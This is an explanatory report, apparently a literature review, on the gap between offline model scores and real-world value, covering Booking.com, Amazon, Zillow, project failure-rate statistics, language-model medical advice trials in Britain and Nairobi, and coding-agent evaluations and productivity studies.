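| Balayn and colleagues | Interviews with 18 vision practitioners | A hypothetical case |
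| RAND | Interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers | Mainly the builders' view of failure |
| *It Comes in Notebooks* | Interviews with 13 practitioners | A small European sample |

The larger studies agree that data cause trouble at many stages, that a good test score is not enough to make a model useful, and that communication between developers and other staff matters. These problems are more likely to be widespread because they appear in both published reports and interviews. However, the studies are not fully independent, because the later researchers knew the earlier work. Shankar and colleagues, for example, cite both Sculley's group and Paleyes's.

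The studies cannot be combined to rank causes by how common or harmful they are, because their interviewees discussed different things. RAND's interviewees explained why whole projects failed, so misunderstood goals are prominent in its results. Shankar's interviewees were engineers who described the daily work of keeping models running, so muted warnings are prominent in those interviews.

### Booking.com: better models without better business

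The travel website Booking.com has published some of the best evidence on how a model's accuracy relates to its value. *150 Successful Machine Learning Models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) describes about 150 models that the company built for its customers, including some that estimated whether a person was planning a family trip and others that selected which reviews to display.

Booking.com measures a model's value with randomized trials that compare bookings, cancellations and customer service requests among visitors shown different versions of its website. Its staff run more than a thousand experiments at a time, according to *Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017). Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi (2018) report in *Learning to Match* that all of the company's models had gone through such a trial.

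Bernardi and colleagues compared models of proven value with newer models meant to replace them. For each pair, they compared the change in a score such as the AUROC, measured offline on stored data, with the change in a business measure during a randomized trial. Larger offline gains did not go with larger business gains, and Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, summarizes the result as no correlation.

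The sample was small. Data Science Central reports 46 pairs, but the paper's text, as Motohashi reproduces it, refers to 46 models, which would make 23 pairs. With 23 pairs, a measured correlation of zero has a 90% confidence interval of about −0.35 to 0.35. The result is good evidence against a strong relationship at Booking.com, but a modest one is still possible.

The result also applies only to replacing one good model with another. All the main types of model still brought business value, and machine learning projects tended to earn more than the company's other successful projects. But the paper covers successful models, so readers can't calculate a success rate from it.

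Bernardi and colleagues suggest four reasons why a better model may not bring in more business. The old model may already have captured nearly all the available value. The two models may agree about most customers, so few people see any difference. Developers may have trained the model to increase clicks when the company wanted bookings. Finally, customers may find predictions that are too accurate unsettling.

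Disagreement between models also affects how a company should test them. In an example from Motohashi's slides, the old model is right for 80% of visitors. The new model corrects half of the old one's errors but makes new errors for another 5% of visitors, so it is right for 85%. The two models differ for only 15% of visitors.

Suppose visitors book 3.3% of the time after a correct prediction and 3.0% of the time after a wrong one, and a new model raises the overall booking rate from 3.24% to 3.255%. A trial that analyzes all visitors needs about 22 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. Among visitors for whom the old and new models disagree, the booking rates are 3.1% and 3.2%, so a trial that analyzes only these visitors needs about 480,000 of them in each group. The models disagree for 15% of visitors, so each group must start with about 3.2 million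 people. Booking.com uses this second design and runs both models for each visitor to find out where they disagree.

When Booking.com deliberately slowed its website, an increase of about 30% in response time lowered its conversion rate, the share of visitors who book, by about 0.5%. A larger model could cause a similar drop if it made the site slower, even if its predictions were better. To detect this, the company adds a control group for whom the model does not run at all.

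Large companies can run such trials because they have many visitors and a mistake usually does little harm. Booking.com made 400 billion predictions a day with more than 480 models in 2024, according to InfoQ (2026). A hospital with a few hundred sepsis cases a year cannot test small improvements this way.

### When offline scores predict sales

Amazon found a much closer relationship between offline scores and sales. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied 114 pairs of models that rank Amazon's search results. The researchers tested each pair by interleaving, which shows customers a single list that mixes both models' results, and then scored the models on about two million stored searches.

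The best offline measures counted products that customers had bought. They correctly identified the model that sold more products in 107 of the 114 pairs (94%), and in 98 of the 101 pairs (97%) with a statistically significant difference in sales. Measures based on an estimated probability of purchase were correct for only 62% to 75% of all pairs. A model's offline score is probably more useful when it measures nearly the same thing as the business goal.

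The Amazon and Booking.com results are compatible because the researchers tested different things. Wang and colleagues tested whether offline scores predicted which model would sell more, while Bernardi and colleagues tested whether larger gains in accuracy brought larger business gains. Suppose three new models improve offline by 1%, 2% and 3%, and raise sales by 3%, 1% and 2% respectively. The offline scores correctly predict that each new model will sell more, but the correlation between the offline gains and the sales gains is −0.5.

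*Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (2018) reports that Airbnb's first neural network for ranking search results brought in about as many bookings as the older model it was meant to replace. Later versions improved both the offline score and bookings, and Airbnb's engineers call the switch to neural networks one of the company's most valuable uses of machine learning.

sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026) summarizes how Pinterest investigated why gains in offline tests disappeared in live use. The models involved help select ads by predicting sales and similar actions. They turn each user and ad into an embedding, a list of numbers, and compare the lists to find a match. In live use, the compared embeddings could come from different versions of the model, while the offline tests used cleaner data.

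This mismatch between versions had little effect on simple models but noticeably harmed more complex ones. Pinterest's engineers decided they could not fully remove it from a live system, so they now test how well each new type of model tolerates it before launch. Besides the accuracy gap this mismatch creates, they found an outcome gap, in which correct predictions could fail to lower advertisers' cost per sale.

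### Zillow Offers and the houses that owners chose to sell

Zillow, an American property website, used price forecasts in a business called Zillow Offers, which bought, repaired and resold houses. In November 2021 the company announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of its houses by about $304 million because it had bought many of them for more than it now expected to sell them for.

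Zillow explained that house prices were far harder to forecast than it had expected, and that expanding the business would make its earnings too volatile. Outside commentators often add adverse selection as another explanation. Owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high than offers that are too low, so the buyer ends up with a disproportionate number of houses it has overvalued.

Suppose a company makes offers on 200 houses, each worth $300,000. Its model values half of them at $315,000 and the other half at $285,000, and the company offers those amounts. Owners accept 60 of the high offers and 10 of the low ones. The company overpays by an average of about $10,700 on the 70 houses it buys, although the model's average error across all 200 is zero.

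Testing such a model on past sales would not reveal this loss, because the model's offers did not influence which of those houses sold. The company could lower all its offers to compensate, but it would then buy fewer houses. Predicting how many owners would accept requires information about owners as well as houses.

Adverse selection plausibly explains part of Zillow's loss, but the size of the loss does not prove it, because forecasts that were too high for every house would also have led the company to overpay. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing forecast errors for houses Zillow bought with errors for houses whose owners refused its offer and later sold elsewhere. If adverse selection was important, the forecasts should have been more inflated for the houses Zillow bought.

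### How often projects fail

A 2019 VentureBeat article about a conference panel popularized the claim that 87% of data science projects never reach production. The evidence for this figure is weak because it is a panelist's remark, with no sample of companies or definition of a project.

Shankar and colleagues mention claims that 90% of models never reach production and that 85% of projects fail to deliver value. The 85% figure may come from a 2018 forecast by the research firm Gartner that 85% of AI projects would produce erroneous results through 2022. That forecast was about errors and did not measure how many projects failed.

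RAND's report is often cited for the claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but its researchers did not measure that rate in their interviews. The report gives the figure as true "by some estimates" and adds that it is twice the failure rate of information technology projects that do not involve AI. Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* presents the figure as a finding of RAND's research and compares it with the rate for technology startups, which are companies, instead of the rate for other projects.

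A newer figure, which Rework's *Anti-Patterns* attributes to MIT's NANDA initiative, is that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail to deliver a measurable return. *Anti-Patterns* describes the evidence as 150 interviews with executives and an analysis of 300 public deployments. Companies that talk publicly about their AI projects are not a random sample. A project without a measurable return may also have helped in ways that nobody measured, or may be too new to show one.

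Shankar and colleagues call the 90% statistic misguided because engineers constantly create new versions of a model and expect to launch only the best. Suppose a company starts 10 projects and trains 20 versions of a model for each. It launches one version in each of six projects, and three of those projects increase its profit. The company could truthfully describe its record in several ways:

| What the company counts | Total | Successes | Failure rate |
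|---|---|---|---|
| Model versions launched | 200 | 6 | 97% |
| Projects with a model in use | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Projects that increased profit | 10 | 3 | 70% |

The meaning of "production" can vary too. Paleyes and colleagues use it for any setting where the intended users can use the product. By that definition, the eye-screening software in Thailand had reached production, so it would count as a success in a failure rate based on launches, even though it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs.

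Large business surveys cover more organizations than interview studies, but they usually rely on respondents' accounts of their own projects. Paleyes and colleagues cite an IDC survey in which 2,473 organizations reported that a significant portion of their attempted AI deployments had failed. They also cite an Algorithmia report in which most companies took 8 to 90 days to deploy a model and 18% took longer. Neither the time taken to deploy a model nor a manager's opinion of it shows whether the model helped anyone. The same caution applies to surveys of teams running language-model agents.

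These studies give good reason to think that projects commonly fail and that the causes often lie outside the model, but they do not support a precise failure rate such as 80% or 87%. To measure the rate, researchers would need to choose companies at random, list every project when it begins and follow them all with the same definition of success, which none of these studies did.

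## Language models in medical advice: patients at home and clinicians in Nairobi

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Researchers have also tested whether they help members of the public in Britain and clinicians in Kenya. The British participants did no better with a model's help than with their usual sources, mostly web searches. In Nairobi, clinicians made fewer errors when a model checked their notes in the background, but a later randomized trial did not establish that their patients did better.

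### Ten scenarios and 1,298 members of the public

Between August and October 2024, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having the symptoms in a written scenario. Their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came out in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, ten months after the preprint.

Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. In one, a student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them.

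The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models or to a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Llama 3 (whose weights are public) and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

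The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants did much worse than the models they used. In every model group, fewer than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the model users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the model users' responses named one, that ratio means about 47% of the control group's did.

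The models alone averaged only 56% on level of care, so someone who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place. The gap is much larger for naming conditions, though the scoring may exaggerate it. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that gave a longer list would have had more chances to match the doctors' answers.

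The study also compared model users with people who could search the web, so it does not show that a model is useless to someone with no other source of information. Nobody in the study was ill. A real patient would have more reason to be careful, but would not have a written summary of the symptoms to copy from.

### Where the right answers were lost

The table shows that much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but a relevant condition came up in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with symptoms of gallstones did not tell the model where the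 pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Small differences between messages could also change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, but only the second mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Emergency care was correct because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency, since the messages were very similar, but a doctor would have asked the first person whether the headache had come on suddenly.

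The rest of the loss came after the model had suggested a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants did only slightly better in their final answers, where 38.7% of the conditions they listed were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell the correct suggestions from the incorrect ones.

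Users' opinions of the models would not have revealed the problem. People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group on either question, but they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions or on simulated patients, because recruiting people is slow and expensive. Bean and colleagues checked whether either method would have predicted their results. They took 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions from the MedQA collection. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

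For the simulation, they replaced each participant with a copy of GPT-4o. They gave it a scenario and told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use simple words and invent no symptoms. The simulated patient then talked to one of the three models and answered the same two questions as the participants. In 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the human results.

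A test that gives scores that are too high can still be useful if it shows which scenarios will cause trouble. The simulation did this poorly. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two to three points higher on level of care. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but even the top of the confidence intervals is only about six points.

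The study did not isolate the reason, but the simulated patients were far more uniform than people are. All were the same model with the same instructions, and in 26 of the 30 scenario-model pairings, they chose the right care either all ten times or never. The human participants varied in what they thought worth mentioning. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one seems to have held back information to test the model. Designers could include such habits in a simulation, but they would first have to observe them in real users.

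### AI Consult and the changes made before it worked

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship but is not a doctor. In early 2024, Penda gave these clinicians a tool called AI Consult, which sent their notes to a language model and returned comments. They had to click a button to use it and did so in only about 60% of visits. They also ignored a good deal of correct advice.

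*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda rebuilt the tool. The new version uses GPT-4o to check every visit automatically and shows a color at each stage, but the clinician still makes every decision. Green means no concerns, yellow shows a bell that the clinician can open or ignore, and red brings up a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before going on.

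Penda's staff fixed several problems by testing the tool with clinicians and watching them use it.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Advice arrived after the clinician had explained the plan to the patient | The check runs as soon as the clinician leaves a field in the record |
| Incomplete patient histories set off too many red warnings | Penda relaxed the threshold |
| Clinicians waited because they could not tell whether a warning was coming | The tool shows a green check mark when it finds no problem |
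| Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once | Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response took less than three seconds |

The slow responses had not appeared in testing before launch. Penda's staff found them only when they visited the clinics.

Even with these changes, clinicians did not always act on the warnings. Penda ran the tool silently for clinicians without access to compare the two groups. In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved. Penda then started coaching the clinicians who had the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic showed others how to use it, and managers told each clinician how often they left warnings unresolved and how they ranked among their peers. Some clinicians had been writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so Penda asked them to write during the visit.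 The share of visits with an unresolved warning fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other.

### Fewer errors in 40,000 visits

Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to have the tool. From January 30 to April 18, 2025, 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits and 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from.

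The table gives results from March 1, when the coaching began. The error rates follow from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) | 17% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) | 14% |
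| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) | 4% |

The random assignment and blinded ratings provide good evidence that the tool and the coaching together improved the records. It is less clear how much the coaching contributed. Errors in diagnosis and treatment fell more after the coaching started, but by then the tool was also faster and the clinicians had more practice. The reduction in errors in choosing tests was slightly larger in the first month.

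A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only what the clinicians had written down. The tool led clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were typically about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. A fuller note can make the same care look better. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference than to create one.

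The measured benefit was larger when language models did the grading than when physicians did. With GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, as the grader, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had written their notes with a language model checking them, and a similar model then graded the result.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of visits. Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got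 the medicine they wanted.

The tool also took up time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it, which matters in a busy clinic.

OpenAI funded the study, chose the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 researchers worked there. The blinding makes it unlikely that OpenAI's involvement influenced individual ratings, but the company sells the model and so has an interest in how the results are analyzed and presented. OpenAI presents the project as a way to close the "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and how people use them.

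### The later trial: treatment failures

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether the tool helps patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in the research. Two Penda researchers with stock options in the company did take part.

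The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and analyzed 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return with the same symptoms, a need for emergency care, or harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Family physicians judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

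Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

The raw and adjusted results can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% of patients in the group without it. Suppose treatment normally fails for 3% of patients at one clinic and 1% at another, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth. If 70% of the tool's group go to the first clinic but only 30% of the other group do, the raw failure rate is 1.9% with the tool and 1.6% without it.

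The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but not a small one. The adjusted results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic for a tool that had cut errors by 10% to 32%. They estimate that a trial measuring hospital stays and deaths could need more than 100,000 patients.

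The trial may have missed some of the tool's benefit for two reasons. It began in the same clinics four days after Penda's first study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably just spent weeks using the tool. In the first study, clinicians with AI Consult had gradually started to avoid mistakes before any warning appeared, and that habit could have lasted. The 14-day limit also leaves out slower benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool led her to find a baby's heart defect, "something I would have missed on any other day". Treating the defect may help the child greatly without changing anything in the first two weeks.

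As in the first study, reviewers rated the records of clinicians with the tool more highly, with about 70% higher odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news release from a British research center involved in the trial, presents this as better decisions. The evidence from specific decisions is weaker. Among feverish patients, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, and there was no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or malaria. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements.

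Clinicians still left much of the advice unused. A panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. Unlike Penda in the first study, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain the low uptake.

After the first study, but before these results came out, Penda's Robert Korom told TIME, "We probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this."

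### An old problem and a new one

Penda's slow responses resemble the delays at the Thai eye clinics, where slow internet connections held up the grading of photographs. In both places, people learned how serious the delays were by watching staff work, and a more accurate model would not have fixed them.

The earlier cases did not involve the loss of information seen in the British study. Patients don't need to know which details matter to have their retinas photographed, and Google's software rejected photographs it could not grade. Someone describing symptoms to a chatbot has to decide what to include, and the chatbot can give confident advice even when something important is missing. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes only that they feel dizzy. The model should ask a question, because dizziness after a skipped meal and dizziness with weakness on one side of the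 body need very different responses. In the example, the model puts its question at the end of the reply, where a dizzy person might miss it.

In both countries, the models only gave advice and a person decided what to do, so these results cannot show how safe a model would be acting alone. The Nairobi panel judged 42 of the 1,000 red warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians could ignore those warnings, whereas an agent acting alone might have acted on them. Such an agent would avoid the delays and lost benefit that occur when people ignore good advice, but it could still go wrong if the patient left out a symptom.

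### Tests with newer models

All the models in these studies are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do better too.

Some newer systems still make serious errors on written cases. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. It recommended too much care in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

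Such results depend partly on the test's format. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compares five models, from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, on the same cases in two formats. The models scored 70.1% in a more natural exchange and 63.6% when they had to choose one of four letters, even if they would normally have asked a question first.

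Other researchers have tried to make chatbots better at getting information from users. In *SymptomAI* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom checker. They expected that prompting a model to ask follow-up questions would make its list of five likely diagnoses more accurate. Such questions could draw out the kind of details missing from the British transcripts, but an accurate list helps only if the user can tell which suggestion to take seriously.

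In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions designed to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the specialized versions as more comprehensive, and their users more often felt prepared. Users in Britain also liked GPT-4o, so people's feelings about a chatbot are weak evidence that it improves their decisions.

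None of these studies compares the decisions of people using a 2026 model with those of people who have no model. Repeating the British experiment with a 2026 model would do that. Its scenarios are freely available online, so newer models may have been trained on them, and a fair repetition would need new scenarios.

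## Coding agents: passing tests and producing usable work

Software development has probably produced more field evidence on agents than any other kind of work. Coding agents edit programs directly, whereas the language models in Britain and Nairobi only gave advice. Agents' changes have often passed automated tests but were not good enough for projects to accept, and large increases in code have led to much smaller increases in finished software. But the studies that compare tests with human judgment used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer evidence is more favorable.

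Programmers keep a project's code in a repository. Anyone who wants to change it submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits. The project's maintainers review the request and either merge it into the main code or ask for changes.

### How SWE-bench scores a change

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, takes its problems from pull requests that open-source projects have merged. The agent receives the code from before the change, along with the report of the bug or missing feature, and has to write a solution.

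The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, according to the research institute Epoch AI. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass and should continue to, so a failure means the agent has broken something. A problem counts as solved only if the agent's code passes both sets.

Suppose a program crashes when someone uploads an empty file. A test might upload one and check that an error message appears. An agent could pass the test by adding a check where the crash occurs. But if the project already has a shared function for checking files, and the same crash can occur in three other places, a maintainer would probably ask for a different fix.

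METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with a fuller review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests for working code, adequate new tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the developers' tests. All four lacked adequate new tests, and one did not do its main job correctly.

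The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, while the original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. A change that fails review can therefore still save time. The estimates are rough, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

### What maintainers rejected

METR (2026) later ran a larger comparison. Four people who maintain the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who had written each change.

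The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, which suggests that their decisions were partly a matter of taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the automated tests. Before the adjustment, maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

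| Model | Changes that passed the tests (95 problems) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. The large difference between the last two columns is more reliable than the trend within either column.

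Some rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Maintainers would have wanted those faults fixed no matter who wrote the code.

The maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests checked, so only the definition of success differed. The sepsis model whose AUROC depended on the definition of sepsis is therefore a closer parallel than the model that hospitals tried on new patients.

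The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had a single attempt. Human developers can usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it, and the human changes in the study were finished versions. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standard. However, the maintainers made the comparison easier for the agents by agreeing to overlook missing tests.

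### The 2025 slowdown and the 2026 follow-up

An agent is useful if checking and fixing its work takes less time than doing the job without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), another METR study, measured this with 16 developers working on 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

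The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). This is good evidence that experienced people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them, but it applies only to the tools available between February and June 2025.

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

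The larger problem was that developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

This kind of selection can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 90 minutes and four would take 30, an average saving of 34%. If the developer keeps the four 30-minute tasks out of the study, the researchers will measure a saving of only 10%.

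METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true speed-up and calls them very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) puts the overall speed-up in the data at 6%, rising to about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a large effect. In addition to the problem of missing tasks, some developers worked on something else while an agent was running and could not say how long each task had taken.

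### A company that doubled its output

Company records avoid some of these problems because nobody has to give up AI for the research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use.

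The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Merged requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose to 2.3 times their earlier level. Some of this increase may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with coworkers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026.

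The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use, which may help explain why short studies find smaller effects. It was 44% in repositories created since 2022, but 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. The developers in METR's first study worked on established projects, so the two results may be compatible.

Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and the estimated effect size depends heavily on the statistical method. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

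Quality held up on the company's measures. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But developers undo a change only when they notice a fault and decide not to repair it instead. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code.

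Human review did not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company once handled, it now had about 310. At the rates in the table, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. People reviewed more requests than before, but much of the extra review was approval without comment.

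This weakens the merge rate as a measure of quality. METR asked its maintainers to apply their projects' usual standard, while the company's standard changed as AI did more of the reviewing. Live sepsis alerts created a similar problem when they influenced the diagnoses that researchers used to score them. The revert rate is better evidence because it depends on what happened after the merge, but it can miss faults that take months to appear.

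Review declined less uniformly at other organizations. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations and finds that, throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

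Review speed is just as hard to compare. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than humans', possibly because the agents' requests were narrower. At the company, He and colleagues compared requests of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those labeled AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to merge.

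### From lines of code to software people use

Merged code is still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures several later stages, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because current developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

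The table shows the estimated combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks alone. A commit is a saved set of related edits, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Activity | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
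| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review it and prepare it for release. If the two have equal weight, a single stage looks like this:

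output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

In this example, code, human effort and output all equal 1 before AI. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays at 1, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise it to just 1.26. The equal weights on code and human effort are only illustrative, but the example shows how a very large gain at one stage can become a much smaller one at the next.

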